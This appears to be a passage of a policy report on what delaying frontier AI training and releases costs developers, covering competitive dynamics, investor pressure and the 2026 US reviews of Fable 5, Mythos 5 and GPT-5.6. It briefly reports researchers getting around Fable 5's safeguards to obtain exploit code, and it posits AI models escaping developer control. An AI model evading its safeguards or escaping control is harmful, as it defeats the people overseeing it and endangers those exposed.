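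Anthropic has not published what the delay cost or how many chips it had reserved for the run. If it had reserved computing power equal to 300,000 H100s, about as much as Colossus 1 provides, and paid $2.50 an hour for each, K would be $18 million a day. A six-week delay would then cost $756 million if the chips sat idle, or $151 million if the company still got 80 percent of their value. At its third-quarter rate, the company would spend about $4.5 billion on all its computing over six weeks.

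It is also uncertain how much the decision postponed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted the announcement. A commenter asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have used the chips for post-training anyway. If so, the delay overlapped with work already planned, and d was less than 42 days. Another commenter thought an employee would probably expose the company if the pause were a pretence. Neither commenter had inside information.

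Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed, but the rise is weak evidence of what they thought of the delay, because the price had fallen the week before and the same essay contained several other proposals.

A second case is less documented. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the breach of Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI was responding to an emergency, so it had less chance than Anthropic to plan other work for its chips.

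### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Amodei described a six-week delay as "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The day after the announcement, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), which estimated that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low.

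The numbers differ because six weeks is the delay to the start of one stage of one project, while two to three days is how much later AI in general becomes dangerous, according to the group's model of AI progress.

The model gives such a small number mainly because research continues during the delay. Engineers can still run experiments and improve existing models with reinforcement learning, and they can use the company's current AI models to help. They can then apply what they learn to the pretraining run. Suppose better methods reduce the computation a run needs by 1 percent a week. After six weeks, a run that would have taken 100 days takes 94, so the company recovers 6 of the 42 days. Epoch AI uses similar reasoning to estimate the longest sensible training run, since a developer that waits for better chips and methods can sometimes overtake one that started earlier.

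The AI Futures Project expects much longer delays from rules that slow the research itself. Amodei proposed one such rule in the same essay, a waiting period between finishing a new model and using it to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for a future law. The AI Futures Project has also estimated the effect of capping the computing power companies may use to make their models more capable.

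| Restriction | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait before each new model may help with AI research | AI can do all AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind | About 2 months later for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for office work |
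| 15 percent cap on computing for more capable models, from January 2027 | Rapid, self-accelerating AI progress starts about a year later |

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new AI model, so the delays add up. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They say the effect is not even larger because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is usually only slightly worse.

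All these figures depend on a model in which AI increasingly speeds up AI research. If progress relied more on very large pretraining runs than the model assumes, the effect of Anthropic's delay would be closer to six weeks. The group calls its waiting-period estimates highly uncertain.

A six-week wait for a review may seriously hurt a developer's sales but set its research back only slightly. Its next release may come about six weeks late, which customers will notice, but its research won't necessarily fall as far behind. If the developer had a three-month lead over its nearest rival, the late release would use up almost half of that lead, while losing two or three days of research would use up about 3 percent.

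The estimate also suggests that delaying individual runs would not give society much more time to prepare. Anthropic's six-week delay may have been worthwhile mainly because it gave the company time for security and alignment work before training started.

### Which developers would suffer most

Delays would hurt developers most if they have a single cluster, little cash or no product that could use the chips. A large company with 100,000 reserved chips might have enough other work to keep 90 percent of their value. At $2.50 per chip per hour, a 30-day delay would cost it $18 million, excluding any loss from the later release. A start-up with 20,000 chips and no customers might keep only 10 percent. The same delay would cost it $32 million, although it has a fifth as many chips. If it has $100 million in the bank, that delay would use up about a third.

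Google and Meta can absorb a delay much more easily. According to Epoch AI, both divide their chips between their AI laboratories, cloud rentals and other AI applications, in proportions that outsiders can only estimate. If one laboratory doesn't need its chips for a month, the company can probably use them elsewhere. OpenAI has no cloud business of that size, but its data centres hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. A delayed run on 100,000 of them would affect only about 6 percent of its computing.

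Large companies can still be short of cash. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the leading developers are planning data centres that cost far more than their current profits, and perhaps more than they can raise themselves. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $46 billion a year, much less than the $70.7 billion it owes in the year from 30 September. The company told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. For a company in that position, slower growth after a late release could matter much more than a few weeks of idle chips.

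Small developers are not always worse off. MiniMax rents all its research computing from cloud companies. A developer that rents by the hour can stop paying during a review, although the chips may not be available when it gets approval. MiniMax also appears to spend a larger share of its research computing on final runs than OpenAI does, so a ban on starting them would delay more of its work. But those runs cost about $32 million in a year, far less than a single frontier run, and a rule for the largest runs would probably not apply to them.

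Under such a rule, the most exposed developer would be a new company that had raised enough money to rent one huge cluster but had nothing to sell yet. It could protect itself by signing a lease that starts only after the run is approved, if a cloud company would agree to hold the chips. The cloud company would then bear the cost of the wait and would probably charge for it.

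## How competitors and investors affect the schedule

How much a developer loses by releasing a model late depends heavily on whether its rivals have to wait too. Its customers may move to a rival if it alone is late, but they have no new reason to move if every developer is equally late.

### One developer waits, or both do

Suppose developers A and B are about to train equally good models and would release them on the same day. A 30-day review costs each of them $36 million in under-used chips. As before, this figure assumes 100,000 chips at $2.50 an hour, with the developer keeping 80 percent of their value. If only one developer has its new model on sale, customers worth $1 million a day in profit move to it and stay for 300 days, until the next models come out.

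| Who waits 30 days | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | −$336 million | +$300 million |
| Only B | +$300 million | −$336 million |
| Both | −$36 million | −$36 million |

Most of what A loses by waiting alone goes to B. When both wait, each pays only for its own chips and the small cost of earning the new model's income a month later. Even a 60-day wait for both would cost A only $72 million, less than a quarter of its loss from waiting 30 days alone.

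If no regulator requires the wait, each developer decides for itself whether to spend the 30 days on extra safety tests. The tests are worth V million dollars to the developer that runs them, because they prevent accidents that would cost it money. If B skips the tests, A gets V − 336 by testing and nothing by skipping. If B tests, A gets V − 36 by testing and 300 by skipping. Either way, A should test only if V is above 336. But if V is above 36, both developers are better off when both test than when both skip. So when V is between 36 and 336, neither would wait on its own, but both would accept a rule that made them both wait.

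A company can sincerely ask for regulation while racing its rivals. But a company that wanted an excuse to race could make the same request, so the request alone is weak evidence of sincerity.

The example suggests that a regulator should care more about keeping waits equal than keeping them short. The regulator would also need enough staff to review two projects at once. If it reviewed them one at a time, starting with A, B would wait 60 days and lose $372 million, including $300 million from A's head start. Developers would then have good reason to compete for earlier places in the queue.

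The example assumes that customers switch quickly, and some evidence supports this. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) describes how, in April, OpenAI courted software developers who were frustrated with Anthropic's models. Azhar's *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (2026) found that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. That figure overstates how much a late release would hurt, because many of those customers would have kept using an older model if the new one had not come out.

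Falling behind for a few months doesn't necessarily do a company serious harm either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's models did poorly against OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 percent over the previous quarter, to $16.8 billion, because the market was growing so fast.

### Rivals who do not wait equally

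A pause with fixed calendar dates can delay one developer more than another if they are at different stages. To delay both equally, the wait has to start from the same point in each project. Suppose A is ready to start training on 1 January and B on 31 January. If the government stops all new runs until 31 January, A loses its whole lead and B loses nothing. If each developer instead waits 30 days from the day it is ready, A starts on 31 January and B on 2 March, so A keeps its 30-day lead.

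Foreign developers are a harder problem because they may not have to wait. Castro argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that US companies would bear the burden of review while competitors abroad faced fewer restrictions. Castro is writing about approval before release, but a review of training plans would have the same weakness.

How much this matters depends on how far behind the foreign rivals are. Suppose the best of them is six months behind A and B. A single 30-day delay leaves A and B five months ahead, and few customers would leave for an older model. But if A and B cannot start work on each new generation until the previous one's review ends, six generations of reviews would use up the lead. If they can continue research during reviews, each release is a month late but the delays don't add up.

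Models that anyone can download make it even harder to have all developers wait equally, because no government can recall the copies. Castro concludes that a US review would do little to keep dangerous abilities away from determined attackers. This argument is convincing if the downloadable models are as capable as the one under review. If they are weaker, the review still delays access to the abilities that only the new model has, which are the main reason to review it.

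### Less time for safety tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with the reasoning model o3. The newspaper's anonymous sources blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the tests.

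OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That is plausible, and testers already knew o3's predecessor, so they may have needed less time. But automated tests are much less useful for finding an ability that nobody has thought to look for. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had about three weeks with o3, which it described as a relatively short time. No developer has published comparable testing times for a long series of models, so it is unclear from these reports how widespread the problem was or whether it has continued.

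Some companies' safety frameworks allow for weaker requirements if a rival goes ahead. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its framework from the same year, Google DeepMind says it may adopt some protections only if other developers do too. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Substack, points out that Anthropic had reserved the right, from the first version of its policy, to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them.

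The argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little once the danger already exists. This is a good argument about deliberate misuse, because if criminals can already use one company's model to attack hospitals, a second company protects few people by holding back a similar one. The argument is weak for accidents, though. If each of two models has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, releasing both instead of one roughly doubles the chance of an escape.

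A clause of this kind also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else. A public reviewer could avoid that by applying the same requirements to every project, whatever a rival had released, but the companies that had to wait would then complain.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this commitment.

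Anthropic's main reason closely matches the two-developer example. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

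Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on published risk reports, a safety roadmap and outside reviewers, which the company presented as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Requiring a lead makes commercial sense, because a developer that is far ahead loses fewer customers by waiting. It also makes the promise weakest when several companies are close together, which is when they are most likely to cut corners.

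Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes outsiders who now expect the company to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. They have a point if a company drops a promise as soon as it becomes expensive to keep, since that is when the promise is needed.

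It is less clear how firm the promise had been. PC Gamer reports that the original text said only that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the company gave a stronger impression, because employees told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy would bind it "to a mast". The essay also describes how the policy gradually weakened. After Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones in October 2024, SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The essay notes that Anthropic's valuation was higher at each step, but the valuation was rising throughout, so the same would have been true of almost any series of changes.

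Anthropic's later behaviour gives the critics only partial support. In June 2026, two of its staff, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, proposed a global agreement on how to slow AI development, with a way to check that competitors complied, according to To Vima. Its chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and called for slower progress in what models can do. In November the company delayed a pretraining run by six weeks without waiting for anyone else, which is hard to reconcile with its argument that pausing alone does more harm than good. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI also called for guardrails.

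### What investors can and cannot force

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's application to sell shares to the public states to investors that the company's success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. The filing also warns that the models' abilities may advance faster than Anthropic can develop and test safety measures. According to Mowshowitz, it treats slowing down as something for the whole industry to do, rather than Anthropic alone.

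Contracts add to the pressure. The October filing listed roughly $750 billion to $800 billion in computing commitments, depending on the count, and an amended version raised this to $900.9 billion about two weeks later. Leases alone came to $417 billion in October, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Mills reports that missing an obligation could put the company in default on other contracts, force it to repay debts early and threaten its access to chips.

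One delayed training run is very unlikely to start such a chain. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, nearly twice the $70.7 billion of commitments that fall due in the year from 30 September. If a six-week delay cost the company 5 percent of its sales in those six weeks, it would lose about $380 million at the third-quarter rate, or 0.3 percent of its cash. The danger is greater for a company with less money, or if repeated delays slowed a company's growth for years while its payments kept rising.

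Public shareholders will also have little formal power to object to a delay. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Directors who accepted a delay for safety reasons would therefore have a legal basis for doing so, and public shareholders could not vote them out.

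Investors can still sell their shares, which can lower the price. A low share price makes it more expensive to raise money for new data centres and makes shares less attractive as pay for engineers whom a rival wants to hire. The structure also does more to protect the founders' judgement than to ensure caution. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and the founders may want to move fast.

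Some of Anthropic's competitors have similar protection. Founders control most of the votes at Meta and at Google's parent, Alphabet, so they could also accept a delay that other shareholders disliked. Microsoft has no controlling owner. OpenAI's prospectus is not yet public, and Parekh reports that its share sale is now expected next year. Meta has told investors in its quarterly results that regulation in Europe and the United States could significantly affect its business, but that warning covers everything from privacy to advertising and includes no estimate of what a month's delay to a model would cost.

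Anthropic filed as AI shares began to fall sharply. The Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5 percent on 5 November 2026 and closed about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Reuters wrote that investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres.

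These fears concern spending and construction, and none of the reports mentions a review of training runs. But they could increase or reduce the pressure on a reviewer. A developer that finds it harder to borrow needs revenue sooner, so it has more reason to resist a delay. Investors who think AI companies are spending too much may welcome a slower schedule, as long as it also lets the company put off some of its payments.

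Investors also worry about arbitrary government decisions. In June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune that anyone betting on AI companies should have expected the government to intervene. He also warned that unpredictable intervention might make OpenAI hesitate before releasing its next model. A review with known rules and length might worry investors less than intervention without warning.

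### Pressure on reviewers and on safety staff

A company's safety staff work for the people who set the release date. Managers can shorten their tests, overrule their advice or move them to other work, and outsiders may never find out. The State of AI reports that Coxon, a researcher who had joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety, told the Wall Street Journal that the work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. This is one person's experience, but it fits what OpenAI's testers said in 2025.

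An outside reviewer doesn't report to a company's managers, so the company has to pressure it indirectly, for example by lobbying the politicians who write the reviewer's rules and set its budget. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of lobbying against strong regulation. Amodei says Anthropic has long argued for well-considered regulation. Both could be true, since a company may support regulation in general while trying to weaken a particular bill.

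An appeal to national competitiveness may be more effective than a complaint about one company's profits, because politicians can repeat it as a matter of public interest. Castro's article, for example, compares approval for AI models with safety reviews of new aircraft, which take five to nine years. The comparison is a fair warning about how slow government review can become, but a weak argument against a review that takes weeks.

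A reviewer also depends on what the company tells it. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* explains that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 let developers choose whether to give the government early access to their models. The order also allowed less time than an earlier draft had reportedly proposed. When access is voluntary, a reviewer has to consider whether a demanding review would lead the company to refuse access next time. A legal duty to hand over information would remove that fear, but the company's engineers would still know far more about the model than the officials.

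Governments can also misuse a review. Castro points to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, which designated the company a risk to national security after it refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. If the government had also controlled the company's releases, it could have held up every new model until Anthropic gave in. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with the company over the designation in August 2026, but a divided appeals panel upheld it in September. Delaying only one company is an effective punishment because its rivals don't have to wait. Equal waiting times, with written reasons for any exception, would make such abuse easier to see.

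### When caution pays

Customers don't always prefer the fastest developer. Tyler Saltsman, who runs a security-focused AI company, told TechTarget that business customers often think a short review is worthwhile if it makes a model safer or more reliable. Lisa Falzone, the president of a security company, expected some buyers to see a government review as a sign that they could trust the product. If they are right, a developer that waits alone would lose fewer customers than the $300 million in the example implies, and it might gain some.

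Accidents are expensive for investors too. Suppose a serious incident would cost a developer $10 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and emergency repairs. If 30 days of extra tests reduced the chance of an incident by 1 percentage point, V would be $100 million, and the developer would do better to skip the tests regardless of what its rival did, unless a rule made both of them wait. If the tests reduced the chance by 4 points, V would be $400 million, and the developer should run them regardless of what its rival did.

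Some companies have held back models despite competition. In June 2026 Anthropic was still withholding its Mythos-class models from general release until it had better safeguards, although it had given selected organisations access. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results. Both companies had other models to sell in the meantime, which may have made these decisions easier.

The calculation works less well for the worst accidents, because investors can lose no more than they have put in. Anthropic warns in its filing that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage and the company was worth $1 trillion, other people would bear at least $4 trillion of the loss. A company that considered only its shareholders would omit that amount from V.

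## What the 2026 US reviews of frontier models showed about timing

In the summer of 2026 the US government held up the most advanced models of Anthropic and OpenAI for two to three weeks each. These were reviews of release, and both companies had already trained their models without needing permission. The episode is good evidence of how officials and AI developers bargain over timing, but only indirect evidence of what would happen if a reviewer could refuse a training run.

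### How 90 days became 30

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The White House soon began meeting AI companies to discuss a response, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Castro, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced systems to be "proven safe" before release, and compared this to drug approval.

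By May the plan was much milder. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, describe the executive order President Trump was due to sign on 21 May as about as modest as a federal intervention could be. The White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington.

In the leaked text of the draft, which Gizmodo published in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, the review was voluntary. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and the draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The law firm Steptoe, however, wrote that the draft reportedly contained a mandatory 90-day review and that the signing had been planned for early May. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory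 reviews at some point, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), which may explain the discrepancy.

Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found only two notable differences. The new order cut the 90 days to 30 and gave the Secretary of Commerce a formal role. Some industry officials had asked for 14 days.

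Trump had told reporters that the draft could "get in the way" of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had warned him that a review could slow American companies and that a voluntary system might become mandatory. Politico also reported, according to Gizmodo, that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Of these reasons, only the worry about slowing companies explains why the window shrank. The draft already banned mandatory licensing, and the signed order repeated the ban.

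None of the published reasons for the 30-day period concerned how long it takes to test a model. The government may have had a plan for testing a model in that time, but it did not publish one. The period looks much more like a compromise between the 90 days officials had proposed and the 14 days some companies wanted.

A shorter window doesn't necessarily make testing easier to staff either. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, could handle every model that arrived during a 90-day window. They cited a recent period in which companies released six models in three months. At that rate, CAISI would have six models to test at once under a 90-day window and two under a 30-day window. But the shorter window would reduce the number of testers needed only if they did less work on each model.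 If each model needed ten staff-months of work, for example, two new models a month would keep 20 testers busy under either window.

More testers also can't speed up every discovery. One tester said some of GPT-4's abilities took two months to discover, which would have been too late under the signed order. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that 90 days is a real burden in a fast-moving industry, but they thought the danger of cyberattacks justified it.

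### Thirty days before what?

The official text of the order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places the 30 days before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", a group that the developer and the government choose together. Several accounts, including Crowell & Moring's, instead describe the 30 days as a wait before public release, which comes later. The order doesn't limit how long the trusted partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait indefinitely, as an article on the legal website Just Security pointed out.

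If the government takes its full 30 days and the partners then have the model for another 60, the public gets it after 90 days. That is as long as the wait Trump had objected to, even though everyone has followed the order.

According to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, the policy analyst Neil Chilson welcomed the shorter window because it gave developers more certainty, but complained that the order set no firm deadlines. The order limits early access but sets no real time limit on reviews. On paper this hardly mattered, because officials had nothing to decide and a developer could release its model anyway. Ten days after the signing, the government showed that it could stop a model by other means.

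### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even those in the United States or employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

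Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether either covered this case. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but not the model itself. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on enough of its answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

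The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that less capable models found the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, the government did not explain its decision or say what had made the model safe again.

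On 26 June Commerce let a list of approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. By then Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to provide staff to help test them.

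It is hard to tell which of these changes ended the suspension. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier may have mattered less to the officials than the promises did.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had begun discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration before Anthropic's models went offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 24 June Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted a short list of partners to get the model first. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like".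 This was the first time a US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

The limited preview began on 26 June, the day OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone. About 20 partners got access, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*, which cites Bloomberg. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. The company used the time to check whether its safeguards were blocking too much legitimate work.

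Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman had hoped for a couple of weeks, so the company seems to have had a fair idea of how long the review would take, even without a formal deadline.

Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). The changes could have been to the model, its safeguards or the launch plan, so outsiders can't judge whether the 13 days made the product safer.

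OpenAI said the government had given it the go-ahead. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decided for themselves when to release their models. Formally, that was true under the June order. But OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's products, so it had a strong reason to agree to a request.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
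|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction begins | 12 June | 12 June | 26 June |
| Access returns or widens | 1 July, for the public | 26 June, for approved US organisations | 9 July, for the public |
| Length | 19 days | 14 days | 13 days |
| Main concern | A way around the safeguards | The same report about Fable 5 | Ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| Known change to the product | New classifier | None announced | "Many changes", unspecified |

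No one has published a figure for what either company lost. At Anthropic's second-quarter rate of revenue, losing 1 percent of sales for 19 days would have cost it about $24 million. Its other models stayed on sale, and some customers probably switched to those. During the suspension, the forecasting group FutureSearch estimated that the chance of Anthropic selling shares to the public by 21 May 2027 had fallen from about 88 to 78 percent. Anthropic went on to file publicly for the sale in October.

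### Reviewing without criteria or a clock

Both reviews were much faster than the pathogen reviews, although neither had a deadline. Cabinet secretaries dealt directly with the only two developers involved, and customers were waiting for finished products. An agency with dozens of cases could not give each one that much attention, so the 2026 reviews don't show that deadlines are unnecessary.

The speed of the reviews also doesn't show whether they were thorough. Without stated criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials finished quickly because they had answered their questions or because the companies had pressured them.

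Anthropic's experience also shows that a developer gains little certainty from cooperating with one office if another can reopen the question three days after launch. The company says that US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. According to Sexton, the Amazon report then reached officials who had taken no part in those evaluations. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control office, later told Congress that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

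Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass justified withdrawing a model, no company could release anything, because no safeguards are perfect. This is a good argument for setting criteria, such as how much a bypass helps an attacker beyond what other tools already offer. It is weaker as an argument against acting quickly, because officials who hear of a possible danger may have to stop a product before they know how serious it is. They could suspend it for a week or two, with the suspension expiring unless they produced evidence to extend it.

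The June order gave agencies 60 days to design a regular process. They finished by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, and the White House briefed leading companies on 4 August without publishing the result. Other companies would have to decide whether to join without having seen the terms. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes critics' fear that this would give the largest developers a head start. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The agencies may have written the criteria and time limits that were missing in June, but outsiders can't check whether officials follow them unless the framework is published.

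On 29 September, Trump and several AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these dates is a deadline for officials to finish reviewing a model.

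### Critics of the reviews

Both opponents and supporters of government approval disliked what happened in June. The libertarian Cato Institute thinks an approval system like the one for medicines would be slow and open to political abuse. But it considers the informal version worse in some ways, because a formal agency would have to give technical reasons that companies could challenge. It concludes from the Fable 5 case that companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The case is weak evidence for this, since Anthropic says it had taken part in the tests.

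Castro, who wrote for the Center for Data Innovation before the suspension, objects on principle to requiring approval. He compares AI models to publications rather than medicines, and US law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission first. Even the narrow requirement that former national security officials submit their books for review has led to years of disputes over delays. The comparison is less convincing for a model that can break into computer systems by itself. Castro still wants Congress to give CAISI more money for testing.

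Sexton reaches the opposite conclusion from the same events and wants every frontier model to pass a mandatory review before release. Decisions to block a model would be limited in time and reversible where possible. He thinks CAISI's budget of $15 million is far too small for this and proposes at least $100 million a year. He admits that regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, while AI developers release models every few months.

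In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress argues that the government already controls releases, though no law provides for this. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies go to court. It warns that under secret rules, officials could give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other. The example is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that anyone has tried this.

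The Cato Institute and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to replace the informal system with a law. Anthropic took a similar position on the day of the suspension, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear statutory process. They disagree mainly about how much power the law should give the government, so public criteria and a published timetable could win support even from groups that would not agree on a licence.

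### What carries over to training runs

Bargaining over the review window is probably the pattern most likely to recur in other kinds of review, because developers can quantify the cost of waiting and officials can seldom quantify the benefit. A government that wanted a different result could publish its planned tests, and how long each one takes, before negotiations begin.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training, so almost all of their cost of delay came from postponed sales. A review before training could add the cost of leaving reserved chips idle.

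Concerns about a training plan would also be harder to resolve than concerns about a finished model. Amazon's researchers could demonstrate a specific problem with Fable 5, and Anthropic's engineers could build a filter for it in about two weeks. A reviewer worried about what a future model might be able to do couldn't demonstrate the problem or ask for a filter. The reviewer could ask for a smaller run, better security or tests partway through, but the two sides could argue about those for much longer, so clear criteria would matter even more than they did in June.

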